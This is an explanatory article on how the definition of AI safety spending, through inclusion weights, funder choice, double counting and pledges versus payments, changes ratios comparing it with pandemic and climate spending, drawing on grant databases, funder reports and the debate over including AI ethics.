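# What counts as AI safety spending, and how the definition changes comparisons with pandemic and climate spending

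## What a spending ratio measures and which choices it depends on

AI safety spending is the money that governments, charities, universities and companies spend on reducing the harm that artificial intelligence might do. Writers on risk often compare it with spending on preventing pandemics or limiting climate change, and give the result as a ratio, such as the number of dollars spent on climate for every dollar spent on AI safety. But there is no agreed definition of AI safety spending, and the pandemic and climate totals also depend on what is counted, so two careful people can calculate ratios for the same year that differ by a factor of hundreds.

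Whether the world spends more on preventing pandemics than on AI safety depends on what counts as pandemic spending. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts spending on AI alignment and control (getting AI systems to act as intended, and limiting the damage if they don't) at about $1 billion a year. Worldwide spending on preventing and containing disease outbreaks was about $130 billion in 2024, 130 times as much. But most of that money would do little against a new engineered pathogen, the case that worries 80,000 Hours most. Some of it pays for vaccines against known diseases, and some for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. Spending on the efforts that seem most effective against the worst case is probably under $100 million. By that narrower definition, AI safety gets ten times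 as much as pandemic prevention, or somewhat less if the $1 billion, which is an upper estimate, is too high.

People make these comparisons for different reasons. 80,000 Hours wants to tell its readers where one more worker would do the most good, using a method that Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, created for comparing problems. Campaigners use ratios to try to shift budgets. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, addressed to policymakers, argues that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on the military must also believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller. The economist Charles Jones wants to work out a sensible budget. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* uses Covid-19 as a precedent, because the United States "spent" about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones explained to Stanford GSB (2026), Stanford's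 business school, that this 4% is the output the country lost to lockdowns and other public health measures, so it appears in no health budget. For an economy the size of America's, it amounts to roughly a trillion dollars, far more than even the $130 billion.

### The ratio as a formula

Call the other risk the comparator, and write C for the spending on it and S for the spending on AI safety in the same period. The comparison ratio is then

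R = C / S

An R of 100 means that the comparator gets $100 for every dollar spent on AI safety, and an R below 1 means that AI safety gets more than the comparator.

Each total is itself a sum over items: a grant programme, a government institute, a company team. Give item i a cost cᵢ and an inclusion weight wᵢ, a fraction between 0 and 1 for how much of the cost counts. Then

S = Σ wᵢcᵢ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

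and C has the same form, with its own items and weights. The costs are facts, however poorly anyone has recorded them. The weights are decisions.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights can change the ratio. Suppose the three candidate items for AI safety spending are $100 million of grants for alignment research, a $400 million company team that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, and a $1.5 billion department that handles scams and illegal content on the company's products. Spending on the comparator is $20 billion.

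| Counting rule (invented figures) | Weight on grants, $100m | Weight on reliability team, $400m | Weight on scams and content, $1,500m | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 1 | 0 | 0 | $100m | 200 |
| Partial credit | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | $200m | 100 |
| Broad count | 1 | 1 | 1 | $2,000m | 10 |

A narrow count includes only spending whose main declared aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. A broad count includes any spending that plausibly makes catastrophic harm less likely or less severe, whatever its main aim. The middle row counts a quarter of the reliability team's spending as safety spending, on the view that the team exists mostly to improve the product.

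Large items that may or may not count as safety spending affect the ratio most. If the grants actually cost $120 million, the narrow ratio falls from 200 to 167. Counting a tenth of the scams-and-content department would add $150 million to the narrow total and lower the narrow ratio from 200 to 80. Better bookkeeping on the grants would be useful, but it wouldn't resolve whether to count part of that department.

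The comparator's total also depends on how its spending is weighted. If only $2 billion of the $20 billion is spent mainly to prevent a catastrophe, dividing the narrow comparator total by the narrow AI total gives a ratio of 20, and dividing the broad total by the broad AI total gives 10. A broad comparator over a narrow AI total gives 200, while a narrow comparator over a broad AI total gives 1. Matched definitions, which apply the same inclusion rules to both sides, rule out the last two results but don't guarantee a single answer. The matched ratios are close in this example because the two fields devote fairly similar shares of their money to catastrophe (10% for the comparator and 5% for AI), and real fields may not. The 130-to-1 figure for pandemics is plainly mismatched, because it divides nearly all spending on outbreaks by a fairly narrow AI total. 80,000 Hours avoids this mismatch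 by charting catastrophic pandemics at $10 billion.

### The kinds of work

Six kinds of work come up again and again in arguments over what belongs in S.

- Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend.
- AI ethics deals with fairness, privacy, accountability and other effects of AI on people's rights and interests, many of them already visible.
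- AI security protects AI systems from theft, tampering and attack, for instance by keeping a trained model out of the hands of hackers.
- Compliance is the work of meeting legal duties, such as the documents and audits that a regulation demands.
- Trust and safety is company work on abuse, illegal content and harm to the users of a product.
- Capability research makes AI systems able to do more.

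The same work can fall into several of these categories. An engineer who tests whether a chatbot would help a novice make a dangerous virus may be doing research, preparing a legally required filing and protecting the product's reputation at the same time.

### Five choices behind every total

Five choices determine most of what goes into the formula: which kinds of work count, whose money counts, how to divide work that serves two aims, what unit to use, and whether to count pledges or payments.

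Even a semi-official boundary on which kinds of work count can move within a year. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025 with the backing of some thirty governments, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), leaves out those four subjects and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues wanted to complement a United Nations scientific panel that considers the broader concerns, so the omission does not imply that bias isn't a safety problem. Treating each edition's scope as the definition of the field would read too much into the change, and would give a project on bias in chatbots a weight of 1 one year and 0 the next.

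The choice of whose money to count affects the climate ratio most. Philanthropists give $6–10 billion a year to climate work, according to 80,000 Hours. Adding government and grant funding brings the figure to roughly $100 billion, and all climate finance, including private investment, comes to about $1.6 trillion. These totals are 6–10, 100 and 1,600 times the $1 billion spent on AI safety. 80,000 Hours uses the $100 billion figure in its summary chart, which leaves out private finance. The same rule would exclude what AI companies pay their safety staff from their own funds, so a matched comparison has to include both or exclude both.

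Mixed-purpose work, like that of the reliability team in the invented example, serves both safety and another aim. Choosing how much weight to give it is hard even for specialists. 80,000 Hours reports that the biosecurity expert Greg Lewis weighted existing pandemic spending by its relevance to catastrophic risks and arrived at $1–10 billion. Against the full $130 billion, that implies an average weight between 0.008 and 0.08, a tenfold range. Weighting by relevance also differs from weighting by declared aim. A badly run programme aimed at engineered pandemics would score high on aim and low on relevance, so two analysts can both report "weighted" spending and get different totals.

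80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* usually counts only "direct effort", from groups consciously working on a problem, and adjusts for indirect effort in its score for how solvable the problem is. For example, few people directly study how to prevent ageing, but general biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress. Where others have already tried the promising approaches, new direct funding speeds up progress less, so the solvability score is lower. A writer who quotes the spending figure without the solvability score loses this correction.

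The purpose of a definition can also bias it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a rule for limiting the compute (the use of computer chips to train, test and run AI models) that companies devote to capability research. They would rather label a harmless activity as capability work than miss real capability work, because companies might relabel their projects to avoid the limit. That bias seems right for a limit, but in a spending total it would exclude doubtful projects from S and make R larger.

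The size of a field is usually measured in money, but it can also be measured in staff or compute, and these measures can give very different results. 80,000 Hours scores how crowded a field is on a scale that treats $1 billion a year as equivalent to 10,000 full-time staff, or $100,000 per person. Its figures for AI alignment and control are about $1 billion and about 1,000 people, or $1 million per person, so the field looks ten times smaller by headcount than by money. High salaries, the cost of compute and a generous $1 billion estimate may each explain part of the gap. The framework's advice is to use whichever input is larger, which here is money.

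Compute figures come from inside the companies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes how the company allocates its chips. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute for 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their work in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) and sort it into capability and non-capability work. Such records could show how a company's priorities shift. But they can't be used in R until someone puts a price on the chips, because a percentage isn't a total and pandemic programmes don't keep their accounts in GPU-hours.

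The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts pledges or payments. A pledge is money promised, often over several years, and a payment is money handed over in a given year. A $50 million grant paid evenly over five years adds $50 million to the year it is announced if the analyst counts pledges, or $10 million to each of the five years if the analyst counts payments. To show that American government climate grants run into tens of billions, 80,000 Hours cites $27 billion that one federal fund awarded and "up to" $7 billion set aside for hydrogen projects. Both figures are programme totals, and the second is a maximum, so an analyst would need to work out how much reaches projects each year before using either in an annual ratio.

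### Why a factor of ten matters more than 20%

The pandemic totals in the opening example range from under $100 million to $130 billion, which is more than three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The climate totals span more than two. A 20% error in a grant database is negligible by comparison.

A small error in the spending estimate does little harm to decisions based on the ratio. 80,000 Hours expects the returns to spending on a problem to diminish roughly logarithmically, so that each doubling of spending buys about the same amount of extra progress. If progress is k log S, where S is total spending and k is a constant, then one more dollar buys k/S. An analyst who overstates S by 20% will undervalue that dollar by about a sixth, which is small beside the uncertainty over how big or how solvable the problem is, whereas overstating S tenfold will undervalue it by 90%. On the 80,000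 Hours scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, the 20% error lowers the score by 0.16 points and the tenfold error lowers it by two.

A tenfold change in either total matters more when the ratio is close to 1. If the true alignment budget were ten times what *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* assumes, its ratio of 8,000 would fall to 800, which would still support its complaint about lopsided budgets, though less strongly. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' middle estimate of $1–10 billion for pandemics and $1 billion for AI safety puts R between 1 and 10, so a tenfold change in either total can reverse which of the two gets more.

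## Adding up grants, public programmes and university research

Most narrow counts of AI safety spending begin with grant records, because large foundations publish their grants while companies and governments rarely itemise their safety work. An analyst chooses which funders to include, downloads their records, keeps the grants that aim to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, assigns each one to a year, removes money that one funder passed to another, and adds up the rest. These choices can move the 2024 total from about $110 million to more than twice that.

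### Early counts

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), from the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the first attempts to add up AI safety spending. The Centre promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. It counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer science on neighbouring topics, such as verifying that software behaves as specified, because the relevance of that work was hard to judge. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, the Centre estimated the share. It put spending at $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

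The 2017 figure is also quoted as about $9 million. The difference probably comes from whether the total includes the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The Centre for Effective Altruism guessed $1 million for it, and the individual budgets add up to about $10 million with that amount and $9 million without it.

The Centre tried to count money in the year the work was done. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, awarded a round of research grants in 2015. The Centre assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. It also counted safety researchers at companies, at roughly $300,000 each.

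80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts AI safety spending in 2019 at $40 million, as estimated in early 2020. Most of that figure comes from the grants database of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Because that funder often awards three or more years of money at once, 80,000 Hours averaged its grants over 2017–2019. It then guessed how much smaller donors gave and used its impressions to split that amount between AI and other causes. The estimate excludes donors who didn't give as part of effective altruism, a boundary that 80,000 Hours called "very vague".

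The $40 million is one movement's giving, and it leaves out the company researchers who made up about a quarter of the 2016 total. The $40 million and $6.56 million figures therefore measure different things, and dividing one by the other does not show a sixfold rise in three years.

### A count for 2024, and a projection 70% higher

Stephen McAleese's count of AI safety spending, last updated in January 2025, lists each funder separately and totals $111.2 million. It covers research that reduces risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and doesn't try to measure spending on fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation or effects on jobs, though whether those subjects belong in the total is disputed. For some funders, McAleese counted only the grants that fit this definition. McAleese estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn mainly finances,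 made $19.86 million in grants, of which $13.2 million went to AI safety. For the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller charity fund, it was $4 million out of $5.4 million.

Before the year's data were available, a reader projected $189 million for that year, based on McAleese's earlier figures and a few other sources.

| 2024, $ million | Reader's projection | McAleese's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
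| AI companies' own safety teams | 30 | – | 30 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | 20 | – | 20 |
| Coefficient Giving | 80 | 63.6 | 16.4 |
| Jaan Tallinn / Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 13.2 | 6.8 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | – | 9.9 | −9.9 |
| US National Science Foundation | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| AI Safety Fund (several AI companies) | – | 3 | −3 |
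| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Smaller donors and platforms | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| **Total** | **189** | **111.2** | **77.8** |

The reader included company safety teams and a British government taskforce, which are not in McAleese's table, and these account for $50 million of the $77.8 million gap. McAleese separately estimates spending on the company teams at about $32 million a year. The reader's figure of $20 million a year for the taskforce is also a guess about timing. The British government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, which would last about six years at that rate.

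Another $25 million of the difference comes from the Future of Life Institute, which received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million on paper in 2021. The reader assumed that the institute could convert about half of it to cash and give that away over ten years, or $30 million a year. Its 2024 grant programmes came to roughly $5 million. A grant-maker may hold a donation for years before anyone spends it on safety.

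The remaining positive differences, for Coefficient Giving and Tallinn, arise because forecasts were higher than the recorded grants. In the other direction, the reader left out two company-funded programmes and used half of McAleese's figure for the National Science Foundation, an American government agency that funds basic research.

McAleese's table also has an awkward boundary. It includes OpenAI's $9.9 million because OpenAI gave the money to outside researchers. If OpenAI had hired the same people to do the same work, the table would have left them out, and the total would have been lower for the same amount of safety research.

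Both totals now look too low. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building institutions for the field) at $168 million, compared with McAleese's $63.6 million. Some of the gap may be definitional, since McAleese set out to count research, and some probably comes from grants that never reached the public database. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now puts its 2024 giving at $41 million, about twice the total McAleese used. Using Coefficient's own figure, and applying the same two-thirds AI share to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's new total, raises McAleese's total to about $230 million. The world spent $130 billion on disease outbreaks in 2024, so the ratio of that spending to AI safety spending falls from about 1,170 to about 565.

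### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best list of funders for the following years. Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects, updated these figures on 1 November 2026.

| $ million | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
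| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| **Sum of the rows** | **566** | **1,852** |

The sum for 2025 is about five times McAleese's 2024 total of $111.2 million, and the sum for 2026 is about seventeen times that total. An analyst who uses the 2024 figure for AI safety today understates spending by more than a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. Only part of the increase is growth. Coefficient Giving's series, which presumably keeps to one definition, rises sixfold, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. New funders, fuller records and optimistic forecasts account for the rest.

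Even the largest item, Coefficient's giving, is uncertain, with at least three defensible figures for 2025. The public grant list of its main AI fund shows $324 million, while Coefficient's own total is $351 million. Manifund adds $85 million from a second Coefficient fund, for global catastrophic risks, to the $324 million and gets $409 million. The public lists are also revised later and can be incomplete. The second fund's total for 2025 was $97 million until Coefficient revised it in September 2026. A $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was still missing from the database more than three months after Coefficient announced it.

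Several lines for 2026 should be counted only in part. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, which include animal welfare. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, had a target of $200 million on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the organisations it supported and finds that 86% of the money went to AI, so about $30 million of the 2025 figure belongs in a narrow count. The 2026 total is roughly $1.2 billion if it includes only Coefficient's $1 billion and what a handful of others had already raised, allocated or given by November. The true total is probably between that and $1.85 billion. This is consistent with *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, in which Hazell (2026) judged in March that grant-makers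 were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and would soon pass $1 billion.

Manifund (2026) also runs Trace, a database of AI safety grants. It warns that AI did most of the tagging by cause and that some totals for funders that don't report are estimates. Individual grants account for only 9% of the money that Trace attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes fast grants to fill urgent gaps.

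Government spending is harder to add. The British taskforce became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models and does research with its own staff. Their salaries never appear in a grants database, though they would if the same people worked at a charity. McAleese's 2025 list of safety organisations has 75 people at the institute. At $200,000 to $300,000 each, they would cost $15–23 million a year before compute, which could add a lot more. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million for outside research. The US National Science Foundation's safety programme was worth $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024. The foundation now runs AI Forge with the defence research agency DARPA, offering universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. These items add tens of millions of dollars to the philanthropic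 total, which would have mattered a great deal in 2024 but matters much less against a total of $1.2 billion or more.

### When the same dollar appears twice

Grant-makers often give to other grant-makers. If each one reports everything that it gives, the sum of their reports is larger than the amount that reaches people doing the work. The correction is the one that accountants use for a group of companies that trade with each other:

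T = Σ gᵢ − Σ tᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is everything that funder i gives, tᵢⱼ is what funder i gives to another funder j on the same list, and T is the total that funders on the list give to recipients outside it.

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Coefficient Giving and made AI safety grants of about $4.3 million. Adding the two gives $7.4 million, but only $4.3 million reached researchers. McAleese avoided this double counting by excluding Coefficient's gifts to the fund and keeping the fund's own grants. An analyst could instead keep the gift and count only the fund's other income, but about a third of the fund's grants went to causes other than AI, so only about $2 million of the $3.1 million ended up in AI safety. The gift and the grants it pays for may also fall in different years, for example if the gift arrives in December.

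The National Science Foundation's programme raises the same double-counting problem, here between public and private money. It was worth $20 million over two years, of which Coefficient Giving paid $5 million. A total that includes $20 million from the government and $5 million from Coefficient therefore counts $5 million twice. Removing Coefficient's contribution or reducing the government's share to $15 million would correct the total, but only the second shows what taxpayers spend. Outsiders can't make this correction for the UK's Alignment Project, because its backers, which include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, haven't published how much each of them contributed.

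Adding recipients' announcements to funders' totals can count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, obtained in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The funders' totals should already include most of that money. A count can use either funders' or recipients' figures, but combining them requires matching the records grant by grant.

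Some of the 2026 sum may be counted twice, because five funds in Manifund's list mainly pass on other people's money: Lightcone Commons, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Manifund itself and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. They account for $108 million. If all of that came from funders higher up the list, removing it would lower the sum by 6%. Longview could add more double counting, because it directs money from donors who may also work with Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient's AI staff, puts the 2026 figure at around $1 billion from Good Ventures alone, plus money from dozens of other funders.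 In the most pessimistic case, all $200 million of Longview's total is also duplicated, and the sum falls by 17%, to about $1.5 billion. Accepting or rejecting the forecasts changes the sum by more than that.

### Pledges and payments

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion. The pledge covers curing diseases as well as AI, and the foundation hasn't divided it into annual budgets. According to Manifund, the foundation made no AI safety grants in 2025. Counting the whole pledge as AI safety spending for that year would multiply the total by 45, from $566 million to more than $25 billion.

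The amounts shrink at each stage between promise and payment. The foundation planned to invest more than $1 billion across its programmes within a year. By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million, approved grant agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a report in Inside Philanthropy that Manifund cites. These figures cover all the foundation's causes. In June it was finalising at least $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and the effects of AI on young people. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of those grants. A narrow count of payments would therefore include an unknown fraction of the $200 million, which is itself less than 1% of the pledge. Manifund's $250 million for 2026 is an estimate of what the foundation will commit rather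 than pay.

Some promises don't lead to payments. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign of the money, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website. Other promises are spread over several years. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Nvidia has promised British AI safety and security researchers compute worth $250 million over five years, which would be $50 million a year in chips rather than cash.

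The less dramatic version of the problem affects Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, which is a figure for commitments. It includes $68 million for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, over three years, and more than $70 million for the safety lab Redwood Research over two. In a steady year this would hardly matter, because payments on old grants would make up for the unpaid part of new ones. But Coefficient's giving is growing fast. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that it paid every grant in three equal yearly instalments, starting in the year of the award. Payments in 2026 would then be

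($168m + $351m + $1,000m) / 3 ≈ $506m

or about half the commitments. It is the same calculation as 80,000 Hours' three-year average for 2019. Real grants vary in length, so the true figure is probably higher, but a count of payments for 2026 could easily be hundreds of millions of dollars below a count of commitments. Commitments are the better guide to what funders now think the field deserves. For an annual ratio, the other risk's budget is usually a record of money spent, and payments match it better.

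### University research

Universities do a lot of research that resembles AI safety work: how to make systems robust to unusual inputs, how to explain their decisions, how to train them without dangerous trial and error. Few of the people doing it would call it work on catastrophic risk. Some analysts therefore give it a small inclusion weight. With U for the cost of the loosely related research and d for the weight, the total becomes

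S = N + dU

where N is the narrow count without it. One rough estimate of this kind concluded that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as the whole effective altruism movement, because even a heavily discounted share of something so large is large.

McAleese was much stricter. The possible range ran from $220,000 a year, counting only academics with ties to effective altruism, to $64 million, counting all the others too. McAleese settled on about $1 million on top of the National Science Foundation's programme. Grants from Coefficient Giving and similar funders already support many of the best-known academic safety groups, so N includes most of their cost, and adding it to U would count it twice. It's also hard to decide what U should include. Universities train most of the people who later work on AI safety, so a generous analyst could count part of the cost of computer science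 degrees.

When the total is small, the choice of d can easily matter more than everything else in it. The National Science Foundation spends about $1 billion a year on computer science. If U were that whole budget, purely for illustration, a d of 1% would add $10 million and a d of 10% would add $100 million. The higher figure would have nearly doubled McAleese's total for 2024, but it would add only 7% to a total of $1.5 billion for 2026. A global U would be several times larger, since American computer science is only part of the world's, but d still matters less each year as spending whose declared purpose is safety grows.

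McAleese's figure of $1 million seems too low as an estimate of relevant research. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to a similar count, saying that much academic safety work happens in places that don't use the label. But the figure is closer to what a narrow count should give, since that includes only work whose main declared aim is AI safety. An analyst who prefers to weight by relevance should include the unlabelled work, and should also include relevant work in biology departments when counting pandemic spending.

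### Political donations

In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million in the current election cycle to support American candidates who favour regulating AI. A cycle lasts two years, so that is about $24 million a year.

McAleese's definition excludes this money because campaigning isn't research. It is less clear whether a narrow count by declared aim would include it. Regulation is one way to prevent a catastrophe, and most grant totals include charities' spending on AI policy, so it would be odd to count a think tank that drafts a bill but not a campaign to elect people who would vote for it. Yet donors told Curi that their main motive was fear that the industry's own political spending would frighten candidates into silence, rather than support for any particular policy. One of them, the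 investor Jacob Eliosoff, looks for politicians in both parties who seem open to taking AI risks seriously. That is closer to a safety aim, but people could equally favour regulation because they worry about children's use of chatbots or the electricity that data centres need.

A weight of one half would be reasonable for a narrow count that leans inclusive, and it would add about $12 million a year. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, has raised $11.7 million, but Curi's $48 million already includes that group, so the two figures shouldn't be added. The industry's supporters also spend against regulation through groups such as Leading the Future, which still had more than $31 million in mid-2026. That money shouldn't be subtracted, because the total would then be a guess about who is winning rather than a measure of effort. A matched comparison would also need to count the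 donations people make to candidates because of their climate policies, which climate totals rarely include.

### Checking the total against headcounts

Spending estimates should be roughly consistent with the number of people working in the field. McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other work. Removing the staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta from the 2025 list leaves about 1,000.

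McAleese examined the tax returns of two safety non-profits and found that their total spending was 1.6 and 3.3 times what they spent on wages. Rent, travel and compute make up much of the difference. If the average salary is $120,000, which is an assumption, each person in the field would cost between about $190,000 and $400,000, and the whole field between $190 million and $400 million. Grants of $566 million in 2025 are above that range but of the same order of magnitude, and some of that money was for later years.

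The same check suggests that the original table missed a good deal of money in 2024. If there were about 800 people outside the big companies that year, the old total of $111.2 million comes to $139,000 each, which would barely cover their salaries under the same assumption. The corrected total of $230 million comes to almost $290,000 each. The check isn't decisive, because governments and universities pay some of these people from budgets outside the grant totals.

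Headcounts have the same problems of definition as grants. McAleese counted people at organisations that work on AI safety, which isn't the same as counting people who work on AI safety. The list includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but one of the centre's researchers thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from advanced AI. The list includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where the researcher who objected to the count estimated there were about 18. Apart Research, a non-profit that runs research events, appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Chinese groups are largely missing from the list.

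Money is also growing faster than staff. McAleese's fitted trend for the number of technical researchers rises by 21% a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and may almost triple in 2026. Coefficient has been encouraging its grantees to ask for more compute and pay higher salaries. If a safety budget doubles for those reasons, the comparison ratio halves even if the number of researchers stays the same.

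## Whether AI ethics and present-day harms belong in the total

McAleese's grant count excludes AI ethics and other near-term concerns, because McAleese thinks research on existential risk is more important and more neglected. Many researchers would say this leaves out most of AI safety, because they use the term for preventing any serious harm from AI systems, including harms that are already happening.

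*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, calls the two usages the "Catastrophic Conception", in which AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and the "Safety Conception", in which it is about preventing harm from AI in general. The narrow usage is as old as the phrase. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a long-time member of the existential-safety community recalls that "AI safety" was the usual term for technical work on existential risk until shortly before 2021, when "alignment" overtook it. The two terms' associations have since changed again, and a researcher recently told the same author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". A search for "AI safety" therefore finds different kinds of work in different years.

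### The argument over the word

The best reason for the narrow meaning is that it helps show whether catastrophic risk from AI gets enough money. A total that is mostly research on fair lending software is little help with that question. A narrow focus may also attract funding. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* considers the argument that talk of extinction concentrates minds and money on critical problems. It replies that this focus becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust, and that visible short-term benefits can help sustain long-term work. That is a good reason to fund both kinds of work, but not a reason to count them in the same total.

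In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the fullest case for the broad meaning. They worry that the narrow one excludes people who work on safety for reasons other than existential risk, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt existential risk to resist safety measures. They see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. Their evidence is a review of 383 papers, most of which address immediate problems such as noisy data or inputs designed to make a system fail, while only a few discuss existential risk directly.

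The search terms explain part of that result. On 1 November 2023 Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished searching two databases for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design or training. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, then screened all of them for relevance. The largest group in the final set deals with noise and outliers, as one would expect with "robust" among the three safety words. The databases also miss most preprints and online forums, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and much of the writing on existential risk appears there. The review establishes that a large and varied safety literature exists, but it can't establish what fraction of the field is about catastrophe.

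In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson argue that the prevailing, narrow agenda of technical research is inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. If they are right, some social research belongs even in a narrow count, because it aims to prevent the same catastrophes by other means. Their argument doesn't by itself justify including a study of bias in credit scoring.

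Other critics say that the two kinds of work compete, because a focus on unlikely catastrophes diverts talent, money and attention from people whom AI already harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) labels this the "distraction argument" and contrasts it with the "scoping argument", which holds that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for engineers to build into a model. Anyone who believes the distraction argument needs separate totals for safety and ethics, since a merged total would hide the diversion. That seems the strongest practical reason for reporting both figures, whichever meaning of "safety" the analyst prefers.

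"Including present-day harms" is also imprecise. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their 2026 report but kept effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, makes nearly the opposite choice in *How we define AI safety tools*, which includes bias but excludes most work on privacy and public policy, as well as indirect effects on society. Lawmakers also disagree. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts a view of safety built around audits and discrimination with California's SB 1047, a bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. Because there is no standard broader definition, an analyst who widens the definition needs to list the topics it covers.

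### What happens when researchers count papers

Nobody publishes accounts for "AI ethics" or "AI safety" as a whole, so researchers have tried to measure both fields through their papers. ETO has the broadest coverage. It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes research on bias, because ETO assumes that the designers of a credit-scoring system, for example, don't intend it to discriminate illegally, so discrimination is a failure of the system. ETO excludes purely theoretical arguments about what fairness means.

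ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote keyword rules and other heuristics to reproduce those labels. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article, and trained a classifier on the results. Using this method, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, with algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the prominent clusters. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 for 2018–2023. Each count was about 2% of AI research. The latest figures, on ETO's *AI safety* page, show 11,829 articles by American authors for 2019–2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

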